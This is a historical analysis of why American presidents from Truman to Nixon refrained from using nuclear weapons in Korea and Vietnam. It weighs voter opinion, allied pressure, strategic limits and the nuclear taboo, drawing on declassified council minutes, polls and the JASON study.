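The alarm was greater abroad. Officials at Canada's Department of External Affairs (1950), in a memorandum of 3 December titled *Korea and the Atomic Bomb*, contrasted public anxiety about the bomb with the military view that it was "just another weapon". They thought that using it in Korea would endanger the Atlantic alliance and waste the ultimate strategic weapon on an area of secondary importance. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington. His visit is the clearest case in the war of foreign opinion reaching a president, because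 the House of Commons was in uproar and he needed to return with something to show for the trip.

Philip Jessup (1950) recorded in *Memorandum for the Record* that on 7 December Truman told Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down made it no better.

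The next day his advisers talked Truman out of the promise. The State Department had recommended beforehand that he make no commitment restricting American action. Robert Lovett, the deputy secretary of defense, recalled that a wartime agreement had required British consent before the United States used the bomb, and that this had disturbed Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper so much that the government negotiated its way out in 1948. In the final communiqué, Truman therefore stated only that he hoped never to need the bomb and wanted to keep Prime Minister Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British deleted it from the copy they exchanged but kept it in their own files.

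Domestic politics entered the discussion of atomic weapons in December 1950 because participants remembered two senators' anger at a foreign veto over the bomb. This worked against restraint, since the senators' objection helped keep Truman free to use the bomb without another country's consent.

### Bombs for the Pacific and a second poll

In early April 1951 American intelligence reported that enemy aircraft were massing in Manchuria, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, feared an attack that might drive the UN force out of Korea. Truman gave the air force custody of nine complete atomic bombs and sent bombers back to the western Pacific. On 11 April he dismissed MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy of limiting the war. The historian Bruce Cumings thinks Truman gave the Joint Chiefs the bombs in return for their support in removing MacArthur. The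 bombers went home that summer, after China's spring offensives had failed.

About two in three Americans disapproved of Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur, according to Gallup's polling at the time. They were siding with a general who wanted to extend the war to China, though they were not endorsing the atomic bomb. Truman accepted the political damage.

In November 1951 Gallup asked whether United Nations forces should use the atomic bomb "on enemy military targets in Korea". This time 40 percent said yes and another 10 percent said yes with qualifications. Support had apparently risen by at least 12 points in fifteen months. But the new question specified military targets and UN forces, and either change could have made people more likely to agree, so it is unclear how much of the rise was real. In the same survey Gallup asked an open question about what the United States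 should do next, and only 9 percent named the bomb. Another 27 percent wanted to intensify the fighting, and some of them said to use every weapon, so the 9 percent probably slightly undercounts those who had the bomb in mind. In both polls Gallup asked about Korea, whereas the generals came to think the bomb would be most useful against China.

If fear of voters had kept the bomb out of the war, restraint should have weakened as public disapproval of using it did. On 20 December 1951 Truman approved a policy that provided for stronger military action if the truce talks failed, but he left office without declaring that they had. In March 1952 he announced that he would not run again. A president whose main worry was the next election ought to have felt freer after that, though he still had a party to think of. There is no sign that he moved any closer to using the bomb. The National Security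 Council's *Staff Study* (1952), written that June, dealt with how he should obtain advice if he ever had to decide whether to use it. In September, Phillips (1952) proposed in a State Department memorandum, *Truce Negotiations*, that a rumour about American atomic weapons be spread through covert channels in Asia, without any decision to use them, in the hope that the Chinese would make panicky demands on the Russians.

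This test is only suggestive. Even if the second poll is read as favorably to the bomb as possible, half the country had not endorsed using it, which might have discouraged a cautious president. Better evidence comes from 1953, when officials wrote down what they expected voters to do.

### Eisenhower and the "tabu"

Dwight Eisenhower took office on 20 January 1953, having promised during his campaign to go to Korea and look for a way to end the war. The minutes of the National Security Council (1953), the president's committee of senior advisers, show that on 11 February he suggested using atomic weapons. The truce talks had created a protected area of about 28 square miles around the town of Kaesong, and the UN commander reported that the enemy had filled it with troops. Eisenhower thought the area was a good target for tactical (battlefield) atomic weapons. General Omar Bradley, the chairman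 of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unwise to mention this to allies yet. Dulles complained that the Soviet Union had set atomic weapons apart from all others, and he wanted to break down "this false distinction". Eisenhower said that if the allies objected to the bomb, the United States might ask them for three or more extra divisions instead.

The National Security Council discussed the bomb again on 31 March with a panel of outside advisers. Eisenhower admitted that Korea had few good tactical targets, but thought using the bomb would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory and a line across the narrow waist of the peninsula. One adviser, Deane Malott, urged using a couple of atomic weapons. Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the effect would be very serious on allies, who expected to be the battleground in an atomic war between the Americans and the Soviets.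 He and Dulles agreed completely that they must somehow destroy the "tabu" around the weapons, but Dulles conceded that "in the present state of world opinion" they could not use the bomb.

These minutes are among Tannenwald's best evidence, since both men complained of a prohibition they wanted to be rid of. They support her view that the taboo was only starting to form in the 1950s and that Eisenhower's administration resisted it. They also show that little of the restraint was internal by then. Neither man thought using the bomb would be wrong, and both described the taboo as a belief held by other people, which the government could change with effort. Dulles attributed it to world opinion, and Eisenhower gave Europe as an example.

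Tannenwald's own test for a taboo, who bears the burden of proof, gives a mixed result for 1953. Under a standing rule, commanders could use atomic weapons only if their forces would otherwise face a military disaster, and then only with the president's approval. That put the burden on whoever wanted to use them. But the State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*, a record of a meeting with the Joint Chiefs that March, shows outside advisers putting the burden on those who objected. They argued that the country had spent a great deal on these weapons and could test them better in combat, and they asked why the State Department should object. Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, did not answer as an official who had absorbed a taboo would have. He told them that there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" and that the question was whether the advantages would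 outweigh the disadvantages.

By 6 May, according to the National Security Council, Eisenhower was asking whether four airfields in North Korea might be used to test the bomb's effectiveness. He said he had come to see it as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". Bradley doubted that the airfields were suitable. A week later the generals told the National Security Council that Korea itself contained no good strategic targets. Eisenhower still wondered whether atomic bombs might be cheaper than conventional shells against enemy dugouts, given the price of shipping ammunition across the Pacific. General John Hull described tests in Nevada of a bomb that penetrated the ground before exploding. It shook the earth like an earthquake, but he doubted that the damage to troops and equipment would justify using it.

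### The plan of May 1953

While Eisenhower looked for targets in Korea, his staff were preparing for the truce talks to collapse. The National Security Council's *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953), dated 2 April, set out six options. The mildest continued the current level of fighting, and the most drastic combined a large offensive in Korea with a naval blockade of China and air attacks on it. Every option but the mildest left open the use of atomic weapons.

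In *Courses of Action in Connection with the Situation in Korea*, a memorandum for the council's meeting of 20 May, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against going beyond the two mildest options without a decision to use atomic weapons on a scale large enough to ensure success. They warned against using a few at a time. They preferred a sudden campaign in Korea, Manchuria and China with "extensive strategical and tactical use of atomic bombs". They did not list trouble with American voters among the risks, which were war with China, war with the Soviet Union, global war, the loss of allies, heavy casualties and a larger military budget.

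Eisenhower did not reject the plan, and the National Security Council agreed to treat it as a general guide if conditions required stronger action. Eisenhower said his one great anxiety was that Soviet aircraft would attack the almost defenceless cities of Japan. He thought a quick operation would reduce the danger of Soviet intervention, and he wanted officials to begin quietly planting the idea in the minds of allied governments. When he asked about timing, he used May 1954, a year away, as an example.

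The two sides settled the last big dispute, over prisoners of war, in June 1953 and signed the armistice in July. Nobody can know whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan without an armistice. He had approved it as a guide for a contingency but had not ordered its use, and he still worried about Soviet aircraft. But he had not objected to it on principle, and in the months after the armistice the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked him for advance authority to use nuclear weapons at once if the fighting resumed. That autumn, the National Security Council recorded that he wanted to know whether the allies fully understood the American position on atomic weapons.

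In January 1956 Dulles told *Life* magazine that he had ended the war by giving Beijing an "unmistakable warning" that the United States would use nuclear weapons against China. Robert Barnes, in *Ending the Korean War*, traces how this official line became the traditional Western explanation, which praised Eisenhower for accepting the possibility of using nuclear weapons when Truman could not. Dingman disputes it and finds less difference between the two presidents than Dulles claimed. Rosemary Foot, in a 1988 article on nuclear coercion and the end of the war, also doubts that the threats did much to bring the Chinese to terms. Dingman notes that Dulles was answering partisan critics at the start of an election year, so he evidently thought that a readiness to use the bomb would help his party with voters.

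### What officials expected of American voters

The most direct evidence about voters in the published records is a paragraph on American public opinion in the April 1953 analysis. Its drafters in the National Security Council reported that Americans wanted to end the war on honourable terms but did not demand any particular course. They expected most of the public to support the president if he began vigorous action, and also to accept his explanation if he decided that more forceful action was unwise. The paragraph concerns vigorous action in general, but five of the six courses under discussion allowed for atomic weapons. The same paper lists the political disadvantages of using them, all of which concern allied and other foreign governments or what foreigners would believe.

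One of the outside advisers who met the council on 31 March thought the American people would support an all-out effort if the talks dragged on. Bradley told the State Department meeting that the advisers probably thought as many Americans did, and that casualties in any larger ground offensive might force the government to use every type of weapon it had. This is close to what this report calls public enabling, because he expected the country's dislike of losing soldiers to push a president towards the bomb.

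Eisenhower did take voters into account. On 8 April he told the National Security Council that it would be impossible to call off an armistice and go back to war, because the American people "would never stand for such a move". Since he was willing to name voters as a limit when he believed they were one, his failure to name them in the discussions of the atomic bomb is stronger evidence than silence usually is that he did not see them as a limit there. On 13 May Walter Bedell Smith, the acting secretary of state, predicted that Americans would welcome an armistice and then criticise how little the war had achieved. Eisenhower answered impatiently that such critics should volunteer for the front line.

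These minutes are limited evidence because they are a note-taker's summaries, the published versions have gaps, and politicians do not always say when they are thinking of votes. Speakers who mentioned "world opinion" may have had voters in mind too, but whenever one explained whose opinion he meant, he meant allies, neutrals or the UN. On this evidence, fear of punishment by American voters was not what kept either president from using the bomb.

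If voters affected the decision on atomic weapons at all, it was probably by choosing the president. In November 1952 they elected Eisenhower, who was more willing than Truman to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. But most of them were voting for an end to the war and can hardly have known his views on using it against tactical targets.

### Few targets in Korea, too much danger outside it

Generals and diplomats kept returning to the problem that atomic weapons would achieve little in Korea and might start a much larger war if used outside it. General Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, told the State Department meeting that he was very skeptical of using them on the battlefield. The Communist troops had dug deep positions along a 150-mile front, and tests the week before had shown that men in good trenches could survive close to an explosion. In the autumn of 1951 the air force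 had flown single B-29s over North Korea on practice atomic missions, with dummy or conventional bombs. The crews could fly the missions, but commanders could rarely identify a large mass of troops in time to hit it. Vandenberg wanted to bomb the air bases in Manchuria, where he thought atomic weapons would be effective, but that would have meant war with China and possibly with its ally, the Soviet Union.

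The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so retaliation in kind was also possible. Collins pointed out that the UN force was a better target than the enemy. UN supplies came through two ports, Pusan and Inchon, and an atomic bomb in Pusan harbour could have seriously damaged the force's position. The April analysis repeated the point and added that using the bomb would set a precedent.

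The shortage of atomic bombs mattered less as the war went on. In 1950 the United States had roughly 300, and planners wanted them for a war with the Soviet Union in Europe. By 1953 it had more than 1,000. The April analysis still listed the drain on the stockpile as a disadvantage, but only if the services used the weapons in substantial numbers, which the Joint Chiefs were by then proposing. The shortage probably helped restrain Truman in the first winter, but it can't explain much about Eisenhower's decisions.

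Concern about allies lasted throughout the war. It restrained Truman enough that he offered Attlee a promise, and Eisenhower raised it in almost every discussion. On 13 May he told the National Security Council that many Europeans thought global war worse than surrender to Communism, because it would obliterate their civilisation. Smith expected the more drastic options to break up NATO temporarily. European public opinion thus restrained an American president, because he saw it as a danger to the alliance.

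Smith also expected a quick victory to win back allies. He told the council that many of the friends who had deserted the United States would then climb back on the "victorious bandwagon". This fits the argument of Robert Valentine's *Decisiveness* (2016), a dissertation on Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Valentine observes that non-use never varies, so no theory of it can be tested against a contrary case. He asks instead when leaders argue for using nuclear weapons, and concludes that they do so when they believe the weapons would settle the war on good terms or prevent a major defeat. An indecisive strike, he argues, would make the country look inept, weaken its power to deter and loosen its alliances. In his view, civilian and military leaders have struggled to find any use for the weapons that works better than the conventional alternatives.

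The Korean records support him well on the battlefield question. Nitze worried that an ineffective use would "depreciate the value of our stockpile", and according to the April analysis, the weapons would deter less if they failed to bring a decisive victory. The Joint Chiefs would not recommend using only a few. His argument fits less well elsewhere. Eisenhower kept suggesting the bomb for airfields and dugouts after his generals had told him that it would do little there, which suggests that some leaders favour it for reasons other than decisiveness. And by May 1953 the Joint Chiefs believed that the bomb would be decisive in the campaign against China. If they were right, Eisenhower did not hold back in those weeks for lack of a decisive gain. The armistice talks were going well enough, and he feared the Soviet Union.

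Foot's *The Wrong War* (1985), a study of how close Washington came to fighting China, stresses Soviet intentions, allied pressure and limited American resources. The military historian Conrad Crane argued in 2000 that the armed forces planned seriously for atomic use in Korea and that commanders saw it mainly as a way to avert disaster. The two accounts are compatible. Crane's helps explain why the government prepared its bombs for use in the spring of 1951, when commanders feared being thrown out of Korea, and stood them down when the danger passed. Strategic calculation explains most of the restraint under both Truman and Eisenhower. Moral unease also restrained Truman, but how much is uncertain because he never faced a military proposal that he had only moral grounds to reject.

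### The cities of North Korea

American bombing devastated North Korea without atomic weapons. From November 1950 the air force burned towns with incendiary bombs and napalm, and by the end of the war it estimated that 18 of the North's 22 main cities were at least half destroyed. In May 1953, the same month the council discussed atomic targets, American aircraft broke irrigation dams near Pyongyang, and the floods swept away rice fields. At least hundreds of thousands of civilians were killed, far more than at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

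Few Americans protested the bombing. When American aircraft bombed power stations on the Yalu River in June 1952, members of the British Parliament complained that Washington had not consulted them, while critics in Congress asked why the air force had waited two years. The historian Sahr Conway-Lanz has argued that Americans still believed it was wrong to attack civilians, but accepted the bombing because they regarded the targets as military and the deaths as unintended. Officials encouraged this view.

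The public had been just as indifferent to the burning of Tokyo in March 1945, before anyone had an atomic bomb. Its indifference to the burning of North Korean cities can therefore be explained without the permissive effect that Tannenwald describes, in which a taboo on one weapon draws attention away from the others. The rules that the council inherited in 1953 did single out certain weapons. They forbade gas and biological weapons except in retaliation, allowed atomic bombs in a military disaster, and put no limit on how many North Korean cities the air force could burn.

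## What kept nuclear weapons out of the Vietnam War?

North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, a guerrilla movement it supported in the south, fought to overthrow the American-backed government of South Vietnam. The United States sent its first combat troops in March 1965, began to withdraw them in 1969 and signed a peace agreement in January 1973. North Vietnam conquered the south two years later. About 58,000 Americans died, more than in Korea. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, while the United States had thousands in the Pacific for much of the war.

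Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon directed most of the fighting, and neither used nuclear weapons. Johnson hated the thought of using them, while Nixon raised the idea himself more than once. Personal norms might explain Johnson's restraint but probably not Nixon's, so Nixon is the better test of whether voters mattered.

### The 1964 election

In May 1964 Senator Barry Goldwater, then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, suggested using low-yield atomic weapons to strip the leaves from trees along South Vietnam's borders. He had already proposed letting field commanders decide on nuclear use in some circumstances. Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, describes how President Johnson's campaign attacked Goldwater with television advertisements about nuclear war. In Detroit on 7 September, Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon"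 and that no nation had used one for 19 years. Johnson won in November with 61 percent of the vote.

Tannenwald thinks Goldwater's remarks contributed significantly to his defeat. Johnson was far ahead in the polls anyway, so it is hard to say how many votes Goldwater lost because of them. The campaign is better evidence of what Johnson believed about voters, since he would not have spent so much on the subject unless he thought they feared nuclear war. Yet McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later wrote that Johnson never asked his senior advisers how far the public would support using the bomb in Vietnam. Perhaps, after such a campaign, he felt no need to ask. Bundy saw both politics and "passionate conviction" in the Detroit speech.

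In October 1964 George Ball, Johnson's under secretary of state, warned his colleagues that if the war drew in Chinese troops, there would be "mounting pressure for the use of at least tactical nuclear weapons", because Americans would not accept the frustrations of Korea a second time. He also predicted that they would resent a government that had put them in that position. Both predictions could have been right, with the public first enabling nuclear use and then punishing the government. But most of his argument against the bomb was about the country's standing abroad, particularly in Asia and Africa.

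The generals most wanted nuclear weapons for a war with China. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised in March 1964 that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese offensive. When Johnson consulted Eisenhower in February 1965, Eisenhower agreed and said the country should not feel bound by the "gentleman's agreement" against using nuclear weapons. That spring China's premier, Zhou Enlai, let Washington know that his troops would stay out if the Americans did not invade North Vietnam or China or bomb the dikes of the Red River. Johnson kept the war within those limits. He therefore avoided the one situation in which his generals were fairly sure they would need the bomb, so his caution about China explains part of the restraint that Tannenwald attributes to the taboo.

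His two most senior cabinet members also seem to have objected on principle. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, gave several reasons for opposing their use in Vietnam, above all the killing of civilians. At a conference in 1997 McNamara insisted that the decision was a moral and military one and "had nothing whatever to do with what the world might have thought".

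The rule against using nuclear weapons may have been less absolute than McNamara later remembered. In April 1965 he told reporters, on condition that they did not name him, that inhibitions about using nuclear weapons were "NOT overwhelming". He thought the drawbacks, which included propaganda and fallout on innocent people, were too great at the time but might be acceptable in some future circumstances. Newspapers printed the remarks on 25 April, and the next day he said publicly that there was no military need for nuclear weapons in the present or foreseeable situation. Tannenwald considers the original briefing a bluff meant for Hanoi, which is plausible, but an official who was seriously weighing the drawbacks could have said the same thing.

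### The JASON study

In the spring of 1966 some scientists heard that a senior Pentagon official had said it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time". Four of them, Freeman Dyson, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, worked with JASON, a group of about forty academic scientists who spent part of each summer on defence problems. They couldn't tell whether the official was joking. With the Defense Department's permission, they studied what tactical nuclear weapons would do in Vietnam. Their secret report is dated March 1967.

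The four scientists set aside morality and politics as far as they could and considered which targets suited nuclear weapons. Bridges, airfields and missile sites did, and nuclear bombing would quickly have closed North Vietnam's ten working airfields. Troops were poor targets as long as they moved in small groups under trees. Nuclear explosions could knock trees across a forest trail, but men with saws could clear it. Fallout would close a trail for longer only if the Americans kept renewing it, and it would endanger civilians up to 200 miles away. Cutting supply routes like the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of paths through Laos that supplied the war in the south, would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

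The scientists then considered how the enemy could retaliate. American forces in South Vietnam depended on large bases and crowded harbours. If the Soviet Union or China gave the guerrillas a few nuclear weapons, the guerrillas would have much better targets than the Americans had. General Collins had made the same point about the UN force in Korea. Even if only the United States used nuclear weapons, the scientists concluded, it would gain "no decisive military advantage".

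This study makes the strongest military case against nuclear use in Vietnam, but Weinberg and his colleagues were not neutral when they began it. Weinberg later said that his objections were ethical and political, and that he had thought a good military case could probably be made as well. The group chose a hard-headed style because they expected it to persuade officers. They also ignored the existing American war plans, which provided for nuclear strikes on China. Even so, their findings about trails and scattered troops are convincing, and nobody seems to have produced a contrary study.

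It is doubtful that the report changed anything. McNamara did not remember it and said he was already totally opposed to using nuclear weapons. Seymour Deitchman, a defence analyst who attended a briefing on the report, recalled talk around the Pentagon in 1966 of using nuclear weapons to close passes between North Vietnam and Laos. When he returned that autumn, the talk had stopped. He concluded that if anyone had considered the idea, McNamara had dismissed it. Tannenwald suggests that the report might have helped McNamara end such talk.

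### Khe Sanh and Fracture Jaw

In January 1968 between 15,000 and 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded about 6,000 American marines at Khe Sanh, a base near the border with the North. On 31 January Robert Ginsburgh, an officer on the National Security Council staff, asked General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether somebody should look at nuclear targets in case the situation became desperate. Wheeler asked General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific. Sharp answered that a group on Okinawa was already well into the planning, under the code name Fracture Jaw. The plan was to move nuclear warheads into South Vietnam for troops to use at short notice, according to Task & Purpose's *The Top American General In Vietnam Considered Using Nukes*.

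Milonopoulos (2018), in *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons*, reconstructs from Johnson's papers what the president knew. On 2 February Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, wrote to Johnson that he wanted to prevent a crisis in which the generals would ask for tactical nuclear weapons. Rostow did not mention the planning on Okinawa, and may not have known how far it had gone. That evening Wheeler told Johnson that Westmoreland did not expect to need nuclear weapons in the present situation but might consider them if it changed dramatically. The next day Rostow took the blame for letting Ginsburgh raise the subject.

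The planners carried on for another week. On 9 February, Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was challenging Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said in an interview that he knew of demands for nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The same day, Senator William Fulbright asked Rusk about a team of nuclear specialists who had visited South Vietnam. The specialists had in fact gone there to work on an electronic barrier against infiltration. On 10 February, Wheeler told Sharp not to send any plans to Washington, and on 12 February, Sharp ordered Westmoreland to stop planning and to make sure nobody ever disclosed it.

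Publicity therefore ended the planning, or at least ended it that week. Johnson was plainly thinking about the press, since he asked his advisers on 10 February whether they expected "any more trouble on the nuclear matter". But he had shown a week before McCarthy spoke that he did not want to use the weapons, or even to receive a request for them. Tannenwald thinks rumours may already have reached the White House by then, so the timing doesn't completely rule out fear of exposure as a motive.

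Johnson may also have feared China. According to The National Interest's *The U.S. Military Looked at Using Nuclear or Chemical Weapons*, the historian Michael Beschloss believes that Johnson did not think holding Khe Sanh was worth the risk of bringing China into the war. That would explain why he would refuse a request to use nuclear weapons, but it explains less well why he was furious that officers had drawn up a plan, since a secret plan would not provoke China. He was probably angry both because he found the idea abhorrent and because the New Hampshire primary was five weeks away.

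Johnson made sure that Westmoreland did not need nuclear weapons. American aircraft dropped more than 100,000 tons of explosives around Khe Sanh, and Johnson allowed the army to use a new kind of fragmentation shell that officials kept as secret as they could.

The polls would not have encouraged him to go further. Tannenwald reports that about 15 percent of Americans approved of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam between 1964 and 1966. Support later rose to 24 and then 42 percent, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from changes in the question. In Harris polls taken both before and after the Tet Offensive, the attacks on South Vietnamese cities that began at the end of January 1968, about 25 percent favoured "atomic ground weapons" and 55 percent opposed them. When Harris asked whether the country should go all out for victory "using atomic bombs and weapons", 26 percent agreed and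 about 65 percent disagreed.

None of the questions she reports was about saving a besieged garrison. Representative Wayne Hays said that the country would be "foolish and completely stupid" to lose one without using the bomb. More people might have agreed with him if the marines had been close to defeat, but Johnson never faced that situation.

### Duck Hook and the protests of 1969

Nixon took office in January 1969 hoping to end the war within the year by frightening Hanoi and Moscow. He believed that Eisenhower's nuclear threats had ended the Korean War. In July he sent North Vietnam a secret ultimatum through a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, warning that without a settlement by 1 November he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force". Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, began with a navy plan, code-named Duck Hook, to mine Haiphong harbour, and his staff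 expanded it into a campaign of mining and heavy bombing. Kissinger told them to plan "a savage, decisive blow".

Meanwhile, opponents of the war were organising the Moratorium, a day of nationwide protest on 15 October, and a second round of demonstrations for 13–15 November. Nixon called off the attack in early October. He wrote in his memoirs that the antiwar movement had probably destroyed the credibility of his ultimatum. Some of his opponents give nearly the same account. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a 2023 television documentary argues that the movement forced him to abandon the escalation. Because this claim excuses Nixon's failure and flatters the protesters, it needs evidence from other sources.

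The best evidence is a telephone call between Nixon and Kissinger in late September, which Burr and Kimball (2015) describe from the transcript in *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"*. Nixon feared that if he attacked in early November, "a massive adverse reaction" would build up before the second round of protests, with "horrible results". He asked whether he could attack before 15 October instead, so that he would not seem to be reacting to "rioting at home", but he didn't propose to cancel. Kissinger replied that attacking before the deadline would confuse the North Vietnamese and look like a trick, so the ultimatum and the protests together left Nixon with no good date for an attack.

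A few days later he gave up the operation, at some point between 2 and 6 October, according to Burr and Kimball (2006), in *Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal*. The first big protest was still more than a week away, so it was his guess about the protests that influenced him. Burr and Kimball list several other reasons:

- Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and William Rogers, the secretary of state, opposed escalation.
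- Nixon doubted that he could keep public support for the three to six months the campaign might take.
- Hanoi had ignored his threats, and the Soviet Union had not put pressure on it.
- A lull in the fighting suggested that South Vietnam's army might be able to take over more of the war.

Kissinger's staff also had doubts. Lawrence Lynn argued in a detailed critique that a blockade would not work, and another aide recalled that the plan was narrowly rejected because its military results were uncertain. In a severe memorandum to Nixon, Laird predicted a "devastating" public reaction if American casualties grew. The memorandum is dated 8 October, so it probably came too late to change the decision, although Nixon already knew Laird's view.

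Protest therefore probably helped to stop an escalation that Nixon was seriously considering. It is much less certain that he would have ordered it without the protests, because Kissinger had worried since late August that Nixon's resolve was weakening. The evidence is weaker still for the memoirs' narrower claim that the protesters ruined the ultimatum. Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's leader, had rebuffed Nixon in a letter of 25 August, seven weeks before the Moratorium. Tannenwald adds that North Vietnam's leaders had expected a nuclear attack since August 1964 and had planned for millions of casualties without ever considering surrender on American terms. A threat to mine a harbour was unlikely to move them, even without the American protests.

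The demonstrators did not speak for most voters either. On 3 November Nixon appealed on television to "the great silent majority", and in a Gallup telephone poll afterwards 77 percent of those who had heard the speech approved of it. But he had promised them a gradual withdrawal, so it is unclear how they would have reacted to a new bombing campaign.

The events of May 1972 suggest that Nixon had judged the public's mood reasonably well. North Vietnam had just invaded the South with tanks, and few American ground troops remained. Nixon mined Haiphong and resumed heavy bombing of the North, much as Duck Hook's planners had intended, and polls showed that a majority supported him six months before an election. In 1969 Laird had warned that the government could point to no North Vietnamese provocation, but the 1972 invasion gave it one.

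### Was a nuclear strike part of the plan?

In a paper of 13 September 1969, Kissinger's planners listed as an option the "clean nuclear interdiction" of three passes between North Vietnam and Laos, probably with low-yield bombs that would leave little fallout. Another option was to cut the two railways to China with nuclear weapons. Burr and Kimball think the word "clean" was partly meant to reduce the political damage, which would mean the planners were already thinking of critics.

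On 29 September two of Kissinger's aides, Anthony Lake and Roger Morris, wrote that Nixon had to decide beforehand how far he would go, because he could not "confront the issue of using tactical nuclear weapons in the midst of the exercise". The operational plan of 2 October does not mention nuclear weapons, but an attachment called "Important Questions" includes the question "Should we be prepared to use nuclear weapons?"

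Kissinger's own position is harder to establish. The reporter Seymour Hersh heard that when an aide asked about nuclear weapons, Kissinger said the administration's policy was not to use them, but did not rule out using a single device to block a railway pass to China. According to a colleague's memory of a conversation, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, said that Kissinger had lobbied for nuclear options that year. Lake told Burr and Kimball that he had no memory of nuclear planning, and Laird called the idea "laughable".

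In October 1969 Nixon gave up a planned campaign of conventional bombing and mining, to which some of his staff had considered adding nuclear strikes. No document shows that he approved the nuclear options or even asked for them. The protests cannot have stopped a nuclear attack, because nobody had decided to make one, though the expected outrage would have weighed far more heavily against a nuclear attack than against the conventional campaign. Tannenwald reports that Haldeman opposed using nuclear weapons in Vietnam mainly because it might hurt Nixon's chances of re-election in 1972. If this is accurate, it is the clearest example of public opinion acting as a constraint in the war, but Haldeman was only an adviser, and the plan never got far enough for his advice to decide the matter.

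Instead, Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert. From 13 to 30 October the armed forces grounded training flights to have more bombers ready, sent ships to follow Soviet freighters bound for Haiphong and, at the end, flew nuclear-armed B-52s over the far north. General Wheeler ordered his commanders to make these measures "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening. Burr and Kimball interpret the alert as a substitute for Duck Hook, meant to frighten Moscow into pressuring Hanoi. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) notes that State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not definitively explain its purpose. The alert had no visible effect on Soviet policy or on the talks. It carried little political risk for Nixon at home because American voters would not notice it.

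### "I'd rather use the nuclear bomb"

The use of nuclear weapons came up again during the North Vietnamese invasion of 1972, and this time Nixon's recording system was running. On 25 April he told Kissinger that he wanted to destroy the dikes in the North. Kissinger said that this would drown about 200,000 people. "I'd rather use the nuclear bomb," Nixon answered. Kissinger thought that "would just be too much", and Nixon told him to think big. A week later, talking with Kissinger and General Alexander Haig, Nixon rejected using nuclear weapons, invading the North or bombing the dikes. On 8 May he told the National Security Council that "obviously" the United States was not going to use nuclear weapons, but that it should leave the threat hanging over Hanoi.

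Tannenwald attributes Nixon's April outburst to frustration and his restraint to public opinion at home and abroad. Nixon's memoirs support her. He wrote that he had considered a knockout blow before his inauguration and rejected it because of the uproar it would cause. In 1985, however, he told *Time* magazine that he had rejected nuclear weapons because the targets were not military ones. That reason reflects better on him but is harder to believe, because he told Kissinger on 5 May 1972 that he didn't "give a damn" about civilians. Kissinger replied that he did not want "the world to be mobilized against you as a butcher". He was worried about opinion abroad, as Dulles had been in 1953, and didn't mention the election.

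Nixon won reelection by a landslide in November 1972 and could not run again, so fear of voters should have weighed less on him afterwards. In December he sent B-52s to bomb Hanoi, but there is no sign that he considered nuclear weapons again. The election therefore cannot have been the only thing holding him back.

### Tannenwald's conclusion and the strategic reply

Tannenwald calls Vietnam one of the strongest tests of the nuclear taboo, because the United States accepted a humiliating defeat without using its most powerful weapons. She puts the chance that Johnson would have used nuclear weapons at nearly zero, whatever his generals advised. In her view, Nixon and Kissinger did not think using them was wrong, but the taboo still constrained them because other people held it, including many of their own officials. She accepts that fear of a wider war mattered, but argues that the taboo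 was partly responsible for that fear, since a small nuclear bomb would have seemed less of an escalation if everybody had thought of it as just another weapon.

The strategic explanation is that American leaders gave up very little by not using nuclear weapons. According to the JASON scientists, the weapons would not have been decisive in South Vietnam or on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. They might have been decisive against a Chinese army, but Johnson was trying to avoid fighting one. By 1972 Nixon had visited Beijing and was about to go to Moscow, so his concern was damaging these new relationships rather than provoking a Chinese invasion. On this account, each president had a different but sufficient strategic reason not to use nuclear weapons. According to a version of Burr and Kimball's findings on History News Network, Nixon judged that the disadvantages of using them outweighed any conceivable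 benefit.

Tannenwald unintentionally supports this reply. She writes that nuclear weapons were the one thing that might have won the war, but also that it is hard to see how they could have made "the slightest difference" to the outcome, because North Vietnam would have fought on. If the second statement is right, a president had reason not to use them even without a taboo. She could answer that leaders act on what they believe. Westmoreland believed that a few small nuclear weapons, or even the threat of them, might have ended the war quickly, and he thought it was a mistake not to consider them.

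The way officials discussed the weapons is better evidence for her argument. In 1953 Eisenhower and his advisers spent months going through possible targets in Korea one by one. In 1968 Rostow apologised for letting a subordinate ask about targets, and the commanders had to stop their planning within a fortnight. If Johnson's advisers had rejected the bomb only because it would not work, they would have had no reason to forbid the analysis. The burden of proof had shifted a long way in fifteen years, but Kissinger's staff could still raise the question again in 1969.

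Johnson's fear of a wider war and his revulsion at nuclear weapons would each probably have been enough to keep him from using them. Voters mattered less than either, since he never seems to have wanted to use the weapons and held back because of public opinion. Voters and foreign opinion mattered more for Nixon, who had fewer scruples, but the evidence rarely separates their effects, and his advisers also told him that lesser measures would not work.

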